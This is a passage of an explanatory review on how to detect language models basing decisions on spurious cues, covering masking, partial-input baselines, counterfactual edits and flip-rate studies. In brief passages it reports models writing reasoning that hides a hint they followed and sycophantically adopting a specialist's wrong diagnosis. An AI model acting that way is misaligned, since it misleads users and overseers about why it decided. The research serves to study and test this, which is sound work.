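# Shortcut use and conflicting evidence in language-model decisions: detection and remedies

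## What shortcut use is and why accuracy does not show it

In machine learning, shortcut use means basing a decision on a feature of the input that usually accompanies the right answer, rather than on the evidence that makes the answer right. A language model that sorts loan files, reads medical notes or grades essays can be right most of the time for a reason its users would reject if they knew it.

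Suppose a bank gives a language model a loan file and asks it to approve or refuse the loan. The file contains the applicant's income, debts and repayment record, which should determine the decision under the bank's policy. This information is the intended evidence. The file also contains a note from the branch manager, "I would approve this one." The note is a cue, a feature of the input that can sway the decision. The applicant's name or the prestige of an employer could also be a cue. A model that approves whenever the manager does is using a shortcut, a rule that bases the decision on a cue that usually agrees with the right answer but does not make it right. If the manager recommends an applicant who has defaulted on two earlier loans, the file is a conflict case, meaning that the cue and the intended evidence point to different decisions.

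Only the bank's policy makes the repayment record the evidence and the manager's line the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, illustrates this with photographs of birds. Water in the background is a spurious feature if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by the look of the bird, but it becomes relevant, and the bird's own features become spurious, if the task is to classify by habitat. The survey's definition also ignores how strong the correlation is, so a feature that always goes with the right answer can still be spurious. If the manager has never been wrong, the bank's real files contain no conflict cases, and anyone testing a model on them has to build some.

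### A worked example with 1,000 files

Suppose we have 1,000 invented loan files for which the right decision is known. The manager's line agrees with the evidence in 900 of them and conflicts with it in the other 100. One model uses only the manager's line. Another uses only the income, debts and repayment record, but it does so clumsily and gets one file in ten wrong, whichever decision the manager favored.

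| Files | Model that follows only the cue | Model that reads the evidence clumsily |
|---|---|---|
| 900 where cue and evidence agree | 900 right (100%) | 810 right (90%) |
| 100 conflict cases | 0 right (0%) | 90 right (90%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |

Overall accuracy cannot separate these two models, because a score of 90% is compatible with any accuracy on the conflict cases. If A is accuracy on the agreeing files and C is accuracy on the conflict cases, overall accuracy is 0.9A + 0.1C. When that equals 90%, A = 1 − C/9, so A falls only from 100% to about 89% as C rises from 0% to 100%.

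A shortcut scores higher when conflict cases are rarer. If only 20 files in 1,000 conflict, the model that follows the cue scores 98%, while the clumsy reader still scores 90%. On more files like these, the cue follower would make fewer mistakes. But at a branch whose manager is right only 60% of the time, its accuracy drops to 60%, while the reader's stays at 90%. The bank could not have predicted this drop from the original score.

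Separately scoring the cases where the shortcut and the evidence conflict reveals the difference between a model that relies on the shortcut and one that relies on the evidence. But a low score on these cases does not prove shortcut use, because they may simply be harder. For example, an applicant who misled an experienced manager may well be borderline, and a model could get that file wrong even when using only the evidence.

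### Clever Hans

Later tests follow the pattern of experiments on Hans, a horse in Berlin who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. In 1904, a commission of thirteen men found no deliberate trickery, and Hans answered correctly even when strangers questioned him without his owner, Mr. von Osten, present. *Clever Hans* (Oskar Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that explained the performance, which ran from October 13 to November 29, 1904. Pfungst's German account appeared in 1907.

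Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 tests when Pfungst held up number cards that nobody present could read, and in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number. Pfungst alternated the two conditions to rule out tiredness or sulking as the reason for the failures. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. He was responding to the questioners' posture. Without knowing it, they leaned forward slightly after asking, which started him tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count was right.

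Pfungst also built conflict cases. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders nearly led to the wrong conclusion. Hans strained to see around them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could be sure whether he had succeeded. He was right in 72% of those 39 tests. Anyone who counted them as tests without sight, as von Osten did, would conclude that the horse needed no visual signal. A shortcut can look like real ability when the tester has only partly removed the cue.

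### The history up to 2024

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in the work described here. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied textual inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. That rule works for many pairs but fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor." In the standard training set they counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it, so about 11% were conflict cases, close to the share in the invented loan files. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation only in the first sentence, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about negation. BERT, then a leading language model, scored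 84% on the standard test. On conflict cases built against three versions of the overlap rule, it scored between 4% and 16%, where chance would give 50%. Online workers scored 77% on the conflict cases and 75% on the agreeing ones, so difficulty does not explain BERT's low scores. After the researchers added 30,000 examples built on the same templates to the training data, BERT got almost the whole test right, though its accuracy was uneven on sentence types they had held back.

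In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought scattered findings like this one into a general account. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They argued that standard tests miss shortcuts because researchers draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training data. In their toy example, a network trained to distinguish stars from moons could use any of three rules: the object's shape, the number of white pixels, or the object's location in the picture. All three rules work on the training data and on a random test set from the same pool, so the test score does not show which one the network learned. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. A pneumonia classifier failed in a similar way on scans from new hospitals.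 It had learned to recognize individual hospitals, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and combined this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. Geirhos and colleagues recommended several tests, including images that set one cue against another. Standard networks classified an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin as an elephant.

Chat models still use shortcuts. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, introduced Shortcut Suite, which tests six kinds of shortcut, and ran it on eight models under four styles of prompt. One of the shortcuts is to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. LLaMA2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 95.9% where that rule gives the right answer and 0.8% where it gives the wrong one. GPT-4 scored 96.7% and 80.0%. But when the researchers added an irrelevant truth such as "and green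 is not red" to the second sentence of each pair, which leaves the right answer unchanged, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Larger size did not solve the problem either. With a few solved examples in the prompt, accuracy on cases where the clause rule gives the wrong answer dropped from 33.1% for the smallest LLaMA2 model to 1.6% for the largest. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, also found that larger size did not solve the problem across the studies they surveyed.

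Yuan and colleagues reported that asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced reliance on shortcuts. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B on the clause rule, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on conflict cases but fell from 95.9% to 53.9% on agreeing cases. The model had largely stopped following the rule, but it was now close to guessing on both kinds of case. The average of the two accuracies barely moved, from 48.4% to 47.8%, so overall accuracy would not have shown the change. Conflict-case accuracy alone would have made the change look like understanding.

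Recent systems still pick up shortcuts, though less uniformly. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers attached a search-related tag to factual questions while training an agent that could search the web or run code. When they later put the tag on mathematics problems, where searching does not help, the measure of needless searches rose by up to 39.2 points. Putting code-related tags on the same proportion of mathematics training problems produced almost no needless code runs on the main set of factual questions. A correlation in the training data can therefore lead a model to use a shortcut, but does not always do so. Wording can also matter. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) reports that the model GLM-5.3 followed a planted cue in 5 of 50 arithmetic cases under an adversarial framing and in none under a neutral one. With so few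 cases, the true rate under the adversarial framing could plausibly be between 4% and 21%.

### Terms for the tests

Masking means deleting or blanking part of the input and asking the model again. For example, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, removes the question from each item and has three language models answer from the options alone. A counterfactual edit is a copy of the input with only one thing changed, such as a loan file in which the manager now recommends refusal. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the decision changes after an edit. If reversing the manager's recommendation in 200 files changes 30 decisions, the flip rate is 15%. Escalation means passing a case to a person instead of acting on the model's decision.

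The phrase "counterfactual prompting" can refer to two procedures. In the stricter sense, it means giving the model both the original input and an edited copy, then comparing the answers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses this design, pairing each control prompt with an altered one and generating a response to both. In the looser sense, it means leaving the input unchanged and telling the model to imagine a change, such as "decide as you would if the manager had written nothing." This second procedure is better called a counterfactual instruction.

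If the tester deletes the manager's line from one copy of the file, the line cannot influence the answer to that copy. Any difference between the answers beyond ordinary run-to-run variation therefore comes from the deletion. A counterfactual instruction leaves the line in the file. If the decision does not change, the line may never have mattered, or it may have mattered and the model failed to ignore it. A counterfactual instruction is therefore a possible remedy for shortcut use but a poor way to detect it.

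Reading the model's written reasoning is no substitute for these tests. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) gives the example of a prompt which adds that a famous professor favors option C. A model may adopt option C whether or not it is correct, then write a justification that doesn't mention the professor. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) instead defines shortcut reasoning by testing the answer, and counts reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is correct with a hint and wrong without it. This definition is workable but narrow. If a model follows the manager's line whenever there is one, but would have reached the same decision without it, the definition misses the shortcut on every file where the manager is right.

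Researchers hold four views on what would prove shortcut use. On the removal view, a model uses a shortcut if its decision holds when the tester masks the intended evidence, or fails when the tester masks the cue. On the cue-change view, it uses a shortcut if its decision flips when only the cue changes. On the evidence-change view, it uses a shortcut if its decision stays the same when the deciding fact changes, as when a model recommends walking to a nearby car wash even though the errand is to wash the car. On the warranted-reliance view, a cue's influence is a fault only if it is greater than the cue's ability to predict the right answer justifies.

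## Removing parts of the input to see what the decision rests on

The removal view rests on the fact that a model cannot use evidence it never received. Suppose the bank deletes the income, debts and repayment record from its 1,000 loan files, leaving only the applicant's name, the employer and the manager's line. If a model still decides 900 files correctly, its answers must come from what is left. The test requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so the bank can run it on any model that accepts text.

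### Partial-input baselines

Researchers first used this argument to find faults in datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of sentence pairs in which the second sentence is true, false or left open given the first. They trained a simple word-based classifier on the second sentence alone, which should make the task impossible. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and 52–54% of the time on MultiNLI, where always giving the most common label scores about 35%. Such a classifier is called a partial-input baseline, a new model trained and tested on only part of each input.

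The second sentences revealed the answers because of how crowd workers had written them. The workers saw a sentence, such as a photo caption, and had to write one sentence that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. For the false one, they often used a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models separately on the pairs their classifier got right and the pairs it got wrong. The best of the three scored 93.4% on the first group in SNLI and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on these clues. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) also tested models that saw only the second sentence, using ten datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that the second sentence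 also reveals the label in data written by language models.

Some of the strongest recent evidence comes from questions about images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

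The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how much models can answer from the text alone. On MMMU-Pro, a set of four-option questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, and GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its accuracy above that level.

### Removing the evidence from 250 cancer trials

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on 250 randomized trials of cancer treatments from seven major journals. Each trial compared two groups of patients and had a single primary endpoint, the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeded. The models had to answer "positive" if the trial met its endpoint and "negative" if it did not. They were meant to base this answer on the part of the abstract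 that reports the result for that endpoint.

The researchers gave each model five versions of every trial. One contained only the article's DOI, an identifier that reveals almost nothing about the findings. In another, they rewrote the abstract to reverse whether the trial had met its endpoint, changing as little else as possible. The last version added the article's real DOI to the rewritten abstract.

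| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Title and abstract, outcome reversed | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| The same, plus the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The last two rows give accuracy against the reversed label, so a model is correct if it follows the rewritten text. In the other rows the baseline is 58.4%, which a model could reach by always answering "positive", because 146 of the 250 trials were positive.

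Given only the title, all three models easily beat this baseline. Few titles revealed the result, since the researchers had to change only 13 when they reversed the outcomes. A model that got those 13 right and called every other trial positive would score about 61%. Most of the accuracy above that must come from weaker hints, such as the kind of treatment, or from recognizing well-known trials.

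The DOI result is less clear. The 95% confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude start at 57%, so only GPT-5.2 is clearly above the baseline on accuracy. But a model that got no information from the DOI would answer "positive" equally often for positive and negative trials, and none of the three did. Gemini answered "positive" for 55% of the positive trials and 25% of the negative ones. The gap was 31 points for GPT-5.2 and 26 for Claude. These gaps are too large to be chance with this many trials. The models may have remembered individual trials, or they may have used the journal and year, which a DOI can reveal and which may correlate with the rate of positive results. Windisch suggests testing these explanations by swapping DOIs between trials.

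### Why success without the evidence does not prove shortcut use

All three models still classify about 80% or more of the trials correctly from the title alone, so the removal test suggests that they rely on the title. The main objection is that this result shows only that the title is informative, not that the models rely on it when they also have the abstract.

A third model at the invented bank might read the repayment record whenever the file contains one and follow the manager's line only when the record is missing. When the evidence is deleted, this model scores exactly as well as the one that always follows the manager, even though it ignores him when the file is complete. A high score on partial input therefore doesn't show that a model ignores the rest of the input when it is available, which is why Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can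 ignore context, but they don't*, call these baselines "agnostic warning signs." *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes a similar point about images. When the image is present, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used it, so comparing answers with and without the image is only a proxy for whether it did.

The reversed abstracts show that the models did not judge the cancer trials by title alone. Almost all the titles stayed the same, so a model that relied on them would have kept its original answers. It would have matched the reversed labels only where its original answer had been wrong, in roughly 12–21% of trials. The models scored 96–99%. Adding the original DOI barely changed these scores. The extra errors came from trials rewritten as positive, where Gemini missed about four more and Claude about two more. The researchers ran the models at default settings without a fixed random seed,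 so differences this small could be run-to-run variation.

The models could have used a shortcut here but almost always followed the evidence. However, the rewritten abstracts stated the result plainly, and a title or DOI might have more influence when the abstract is vague about which outcome mattered. The edits may also have left odd phrasing that drew attention to the result, as Windisch acknowledges.

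Srikanth and Rudinger had found a more mixed pattern in RoBERTa, an older language model. A version that saw only the second sentence of each SNLI pair scored 70%, while one that saw both scored 91%. The researchers took pairs whose label a simple model could predict and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed, leaving the second alone. For example, where the second sentence was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert," they changed the setting in the first from a green field to the Sahara. The model that saw both sentences could use the first, but not equally well for every kind of label change. It got 76–90% of the edited pairs right for five of the six kinds, but only 42% when the answer changed from "open" to "true."

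Sometimes a model does depend on the cue, but a partial-input baseline cannot identify which models do. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied tests in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and names the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 logs, the benchmark's creators had planted an error in each log, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error. Picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs, whatever the text says. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored 56–59%, although they could have scored nearly 100% with this rule.

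When Xu and Gao deleted the reasoning, these three models lost 42–46 points. That shows the models used the reasoning, but the deletion had removed both its content and the cue given by where it stopped. To separate the two, they filled the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning, which moved the stopping point to the end of the log and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Neither model moved its answer to the new stopping point for any of the 361 errors that the two models had found at the old one.

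Xu and Gao also trained two small Qwen models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored 99.7–100% on the original logs but lost 31 to 99 points when the cue moved. A simple classifier without access to where the reasoning stopped lost 9 points, so the extra text alone does not explain the larger losses. Only the models trained on these labels depended on the cue, although it was available to all the models.

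Answering without the evidence can also take real knowledge. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the grade-school science questions correctly. Some of the models' written reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but they often tried to work out the missing question. On the science test, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where they then answered correctly and in 9% of the cases where they answered wrongly. Written reasoning is only suggestive evidence, but these results fit the idea that some of the success came from knowledge the test was meant to measure.

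Failure on a partial input does not rule out a shortcut either. Suppose one branch of the bank uses blue forms for good applicants and white forms for bad ones, and another branch does the opposite. Neither the branch nor the color alone predicts the decision, but together they predict it perfectly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built datasets with code words that worked this way. They also found a milder case in SNLI. A classifier given only the second sentence scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. With that one word, it correctly classified 15% of the pairs that had seemed to require reading both sentences.

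### Deleting the evidence that the model cites

Masking usually requires the tester to know where the evidence is. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has the model identify it. In the paper's method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, a model receives a claim and a set of sentences. It labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and cites the sentences that justify its verdict. The researchers delete the cited sentences and ask again, for four rounds. If one sentence is the model's only evidence that Queen is a British rock band, the model should answer "not enough information" once that sentence is deleted.

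Immediate sensitivity measures the relative drop in accuracy after the first deletion. It is calculated as 100 × (1 − a₁/a₀), where a₀ is accuracy before any deletion and a₁ is accuracy after the first one, both measured against the original verdict. A score of 0 means accuracy did not change, and 100 means it fell to zero. On FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini scored 54.91 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.79.

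Two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model show how little accuracy reveals about what a decision rests on. Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with their evidence gave 96.18% accuracy and a sensitivity of 10.75. The paper's own method, REAL, which also trains the model to abstain when the evidence is missing, gave 95.66% accuracy and a sensitivity of 99.06. After the first deletion, accuracy fell to about 86% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 1% with REAL.

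A model can legitimately keep its verdict after the marked evidence is deleted if another sentence in the remaining text supports it. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to justify each verdict, but not necessarily all of it. Repeating the deletion reduces this problem. After four rounds, GPT-4o-mini had lost 78% of its original accuracy, but the ordinary fine-tuned Llama had lost only 11%, so remaining evidence is unlikely to explain Llama's behavior.

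The model may have stopped abstaining because the researchers excluded claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information," so ordinary fine-tuning gave it no examples of that answer. But that alone wouldn't explain why it was still right about 86% of the time, since it would have had to guess between "supported" and "refuted." It probably used memorized facts or clues in the wording of the claims. Deng and colleagues attribute such persistence to knowledge from training.

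### When the gap itself changes the answer

Deleting part of the input can give the model new information, though these tests assume it only takes information away. For example, a loan file with nothing under "income" looks like an incomplete application, and a bank might refuse it for that reason alone.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study a distortion called missingness bias. In their main example, a classifier correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan but answers "healthy" when the researchers black out parts of the scan irrelevant to the diagnosis, although the tumor is still visible. They measure the bias by masking random parts of many inputs and comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after. They make this comparison with KL divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match and grows as they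 diverge. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions, replacing words with the string "UNKWORDS." A simple correction to the models' output scores reduced the bias for scans, text and tables, but applying it requires access to those scores.

The same problem affects tests that remove images. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models described images they had never received in more than 60% of cases on average. Without the images, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was asked the question as if the image were there. A model's accuracy without the image therefore depends partly on how the tester words the prompt.

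Testers also have to decide what to put in place of the text they remove. *COFT* (2026), which describes a method for reducing bias in model reasoning, replaces each sensitive phrase with a placeholder of the same length, on the grounds that deleting the phrase disrupts the sentence and swapping in another identity adds new information. Researchers disagree about whether a placeholder is neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and holds that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unusual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that this is true only of models that learned to fill in masked words. Most chat models instead learn to predict the next word and never learn to read padding or blank values as missing information, so testers should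 not assume that a placeholder is neutral with these models.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of replacement can matter. They told seven open models that someone wanted to get a car washed 100 meters away and asked whether to walk or drive. Six preferred walking. The researchers then replaced either the errand phrase or the distance phrase, using three kinds of replacement, and measured how far each change moved the model's preference between "walk" and "drive." The last column of the table shows how many times larger the effect of the distance phrase was than that of the errand phrase, across the six models that preferred walking.

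| Replacement | Errand phrase becomes | Distance phrase becomes | Distance effect ÷ errand effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | a blank | a blank | 1.3–37 |
| Neutral | "take care of something" | "not far from my home" | 1.2–19 |
| Contradicting | "buy a coffee" | "100km away from my home" | 8.7–38 |

For one of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, the measured influence of distance was 9.2 times that of the errand with contradicting text and 1.2 times with neutral text, so two testers using different replacements would reach different conclusions about how much distance matters. The neutral replacement, "Not far from my home", still suggests a short walk and so removes little of the distance cue, while the contradicting one, 100 kilometers, makes walking absurd.

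Li and colleagues therefore use these results only as a rough ranking. The ranking holds for the six models that preferred walking, because distance had the larger effect under every replacement. It does not hold for GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that preferred driving, because which phrase had the larger effect depended on the replacement. Its ratio was 4.2 with contradicting text and 0.5 with neutral text.

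## Changing the cue and checking whether the decision changes

Removing text leaves a gap that can sway a model. The cue-change view avoids this by replacing one cue with another and leaving the intended evidence in place. If the bank reverses only the manager's recommendation, a model that decides by the intended evidence should give the same answer to both copies of the file. This test separates two of the invented models that the removal test could not. The model that always follows the manager changes its decision on every file, while the one that follows him only when the repayment record is missing never changes its decision on a complete file.

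Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, state the requirement as an invariance condition. They divide the features of an input into those relevant to the decision and those that are not. If x is the original input, x′ is any copy in which only irrelevant features differ, and f gives the model's decision, the condition is:

f(x) = f(x′) for every such copy x′

Each flip breaks this condition, and over N pairs the flip rate is:

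flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(x′ᵢ)]

The term after the Σ equals 1 when the two decisions in pair i differ and 0 when they match, so the sum counts the flips.

A model's decision can flip between runs even when the cue has no effect on it. A model that approves a borderline file on 90% of runs will give different answers to two identical copies 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester therefore needs to know how often decisions flip when nothing important has changed.

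The flip rate also depends on how close the test cases are to the approval threshold. Suppose a model scores the evidence in each file from −10 to 10, adds 1 point if the manager recommends approval, subtracts 1 if he recommends refusal, and approves any total above zero. Reversing his recommendation changes the decision only when the evidence score is between −1 and 1. If the scores are spread evenly, the flip rate is 10%. If the bank tests only borderline files, with scores between −2 and 2, it is 50%. The recommendation has the same weight in both tests, so a low flip rate may mean only that the cases were clear-cut.

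### Names, credentials and wording in ten kinds of decision

Basu and Chakraborty's test, ICE-Guard, contains 3,000 short invented cases, 100 for each combination of ten domains and three kinds of cue. Each case has two versions. Some pairs differ in a name, such as "James Smith" and "Jamal Washington." Others differ in credentials, such as whether a stock's "strong buy" rating comes from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or a retail investor's blog. The rest differ in wording, such as "95% of patients survived" and "5% of patients died." Across eleven models, the overall flip rate, which measures how often the decision changed between versions, ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B.

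The table shows six of the ten domains, with all eleven models pooled. The last row recalculates the average without finance.

| Domain | Names | Credentials | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
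| Mean of all ten domains | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Mean without finance | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that credentials and wording sway models much more than names do, and that researchers have focused too narrowly on demographic bias. Their own control edits weaken this conclusion. They made 300 control pairs, 30 per domain, that differed only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant." About 5% of the decisions flipped. Compared with this noise level, the average flip rate is barely higher for credentials, equal for wording, and lower for names. Over the whole test, 140 decisions flipped, about 4.3% of the pairs, which is slightly below the rate for the control edits.

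However, the noise rate cannot be 5% in every domain. Five of the thirty combinations of domain and cue had no flips in about 110 pairs each. At a 5% noise rate, a combination would have no flips only about 0.4% of the time. Noise is probably lower where cases are clear-cut and higher where they are close, so finance needs its own baseline, but the paper gives only a pooled one. The name swaps can serve as a rough substitute. They flipped 4.7% of finance decisions, so general instability is unlikely to explain flip rates above 20% for credentials and wording.

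Only three of the thirty combinations have 95% confidence intervals wholly above 5%: credentials in finance (15.7–31.5%), wording in finance (13.9–28.9%) and credentials in hiring (6.4–18.1%). Even these intervals may be too narrow. Each model saw only 10 of the 100 vignettes in each combination, and if all eleven models saw the same ten, the finance result for credentials is based on only ten invented companies. Ten vignettes are also too few to show much about any one model. A model would have to flip on at least three of the ten to stand out from 5% noise, even before correcting for 330 such tests.

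Basu and Chakraborty also describe a randomization test, meant to show that flips come from the cue rather than from any change to the text. For each vignette, they make 20 random edits, each replacing random words in the same stretch of text. The vignette counts as a win if the real swap flips the decision and at least one of the random edits does not. They take a win rate above 55% as confirmation that the cue matters.

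As printed, the formula cannot do this. A vignette that did not flip under the real swap has a result of 0 and can never count as a win, so the win rate cannot exceed the flip rate. The highest pooled flip rate was 22.6%. The paper reports no win rates. Subtracting the flip rate under random edits from the flip rate under the real swap would be simpler.

Finance still provides the strongest evidence in ICE-Guard. The example company has 28% annual growth and a share price of 42 times earnings. A reasonable analyst could rate it either "buy" or "hold," so a weak cue may be enough to change the answer. Flips caused by wording are harder to excuse than flips caused by credentials, because two wordings of the same fact carry the same information, whereas a top-rated analyst may know more than a blogger.

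ICE-Guard's invented cases may also understate the problem. Basu and Chakraborty built another 300 vignettes from real defendants' records in COMPAS, a reoffending dataset published by ProPublica. GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of the demographic swaps, 14% of the swaps in the source of a risk assessment and 16% of the wording swaps. The last two rates are based on only 50 pairs each, but their intervals start at 7.0% and 8.3%. All three rates are well above those for the invented criminal-justice cases, but those rates pool eleven models, so the difference could come partly from the model.

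A cleaner way to test the effect of credentials is to keep a claim fixed and change only who endorses it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five models on cases involving the mouth, jaw and face, with a wrong diagnosis included in the prompt. The odds that a model adopted the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high when the prompt presented it as a specialist's opinion. A model that would otherwise agree 25% of the time would then agree about 49% of the time. With the specialist's endorsement, the models' pooled accuracy was 35.5%.

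### One detail added to a medical case

In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar of Mount Sinai in New York found a much larger effect by adding a cue instead of swapping one. They describe 100 cases, each with four possible diagnoses. One version of each case gives only the main symptoms, and the other adds a single detail, such as a trip, a job or a family illness, that brings a less likely diagnosis to mind. In their example, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and muscle pain for five days, and the intended answer is an upper respiratory tract infection. The second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria. Malaria is one of the four options in both versions, so the detail changes only how much attention that option attracts.

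The 47 clinician participants were 20 senior physicians, 17 residents or fellows, 8 medical students and 2 people in other clinical roles. Each answered 24 items, half with the added detail, drawn from 21 of the 100 cases. Twenty-two models answered all 100 cases with and without the detail, with the options in four orders. The table compares people and models on the 21 shared cases, using the models' answers to a prompt that asked only for the most probable diagnosis.

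| Group | Chose the suggested diagnosis, without → with the detail | Chose the intended diagnosis, without → with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician participants | 2.0% → 27.8% | 86.3% → 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% → 84.9% | 90.9% → 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% → 59.4% | 99.1% → 39.0% |

This change is too large to be noise. The models almost never chose the suggested diagnosis without the detail, but with it they chose that diagnosis between 53.6% (GPT-5.5) and 100% (Gemma 4 26B) of the time. Every model exceeded the clinicians' average. The detail raised the models' rate by 57.6 percentage points more than it raised the clinicians' (95% interval 50.2 to 65.2).

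The clinicians' average is less reliable than the models' because a different mix of participants could have changed it substantially. Twelve family doctors chose the suggested diagnosis 4.9% of the time. The 26 participants from the United States chose it 40.7% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the 17 from Israel. These groups are small, and the researchers treat the differences as exploratory. When the detail was present, participants took a median of 9 seconds to answer correctly and 12 seconds to give an answer that followed the detail. The study therefore compares models with people answering a quick quiz, who could not question or examine the patient.

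The 21 shared cases were also unusually favorable to a large effect. The main panel of 20 models went from 1.6% to 88.7% on those cases, but from 23.1% to 57.9% over all 100. If each case counts equally, the panel went from about 29% to about 50% on the other 79, a rise of 21 points compared with 87 on the shared cases.

Even without the added detail, the panel gave the intended answer only about 54% of the time on those 79 cases. The cases may be harder, or the intended answers may be open to dispute. Nadkarni and Omar defend the intended answers by citing the clinicians' 86% agreement with them, but the clinicians saw only the 21 shared cases. The jump from 1.4% to 84.9% therefore applies to cases that the models nearly always got right without the detail. Over the full set, the effect is still large, at about 35 points.

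### Whether the added detail is really irrelevant

The invariance condition applies only to features that should not affect the decision. Physicians on the study team revised or removed any case in which the added detail made the suggested diagnosis the most probable. Nadkarni and Omar also argue that because they compare two versions of the same case, the result does not depend on how common each disease is locally. This is true of the size of the detail's influence, but whether that influence is a mistake depends on how common the diseases are among patients with that detail.

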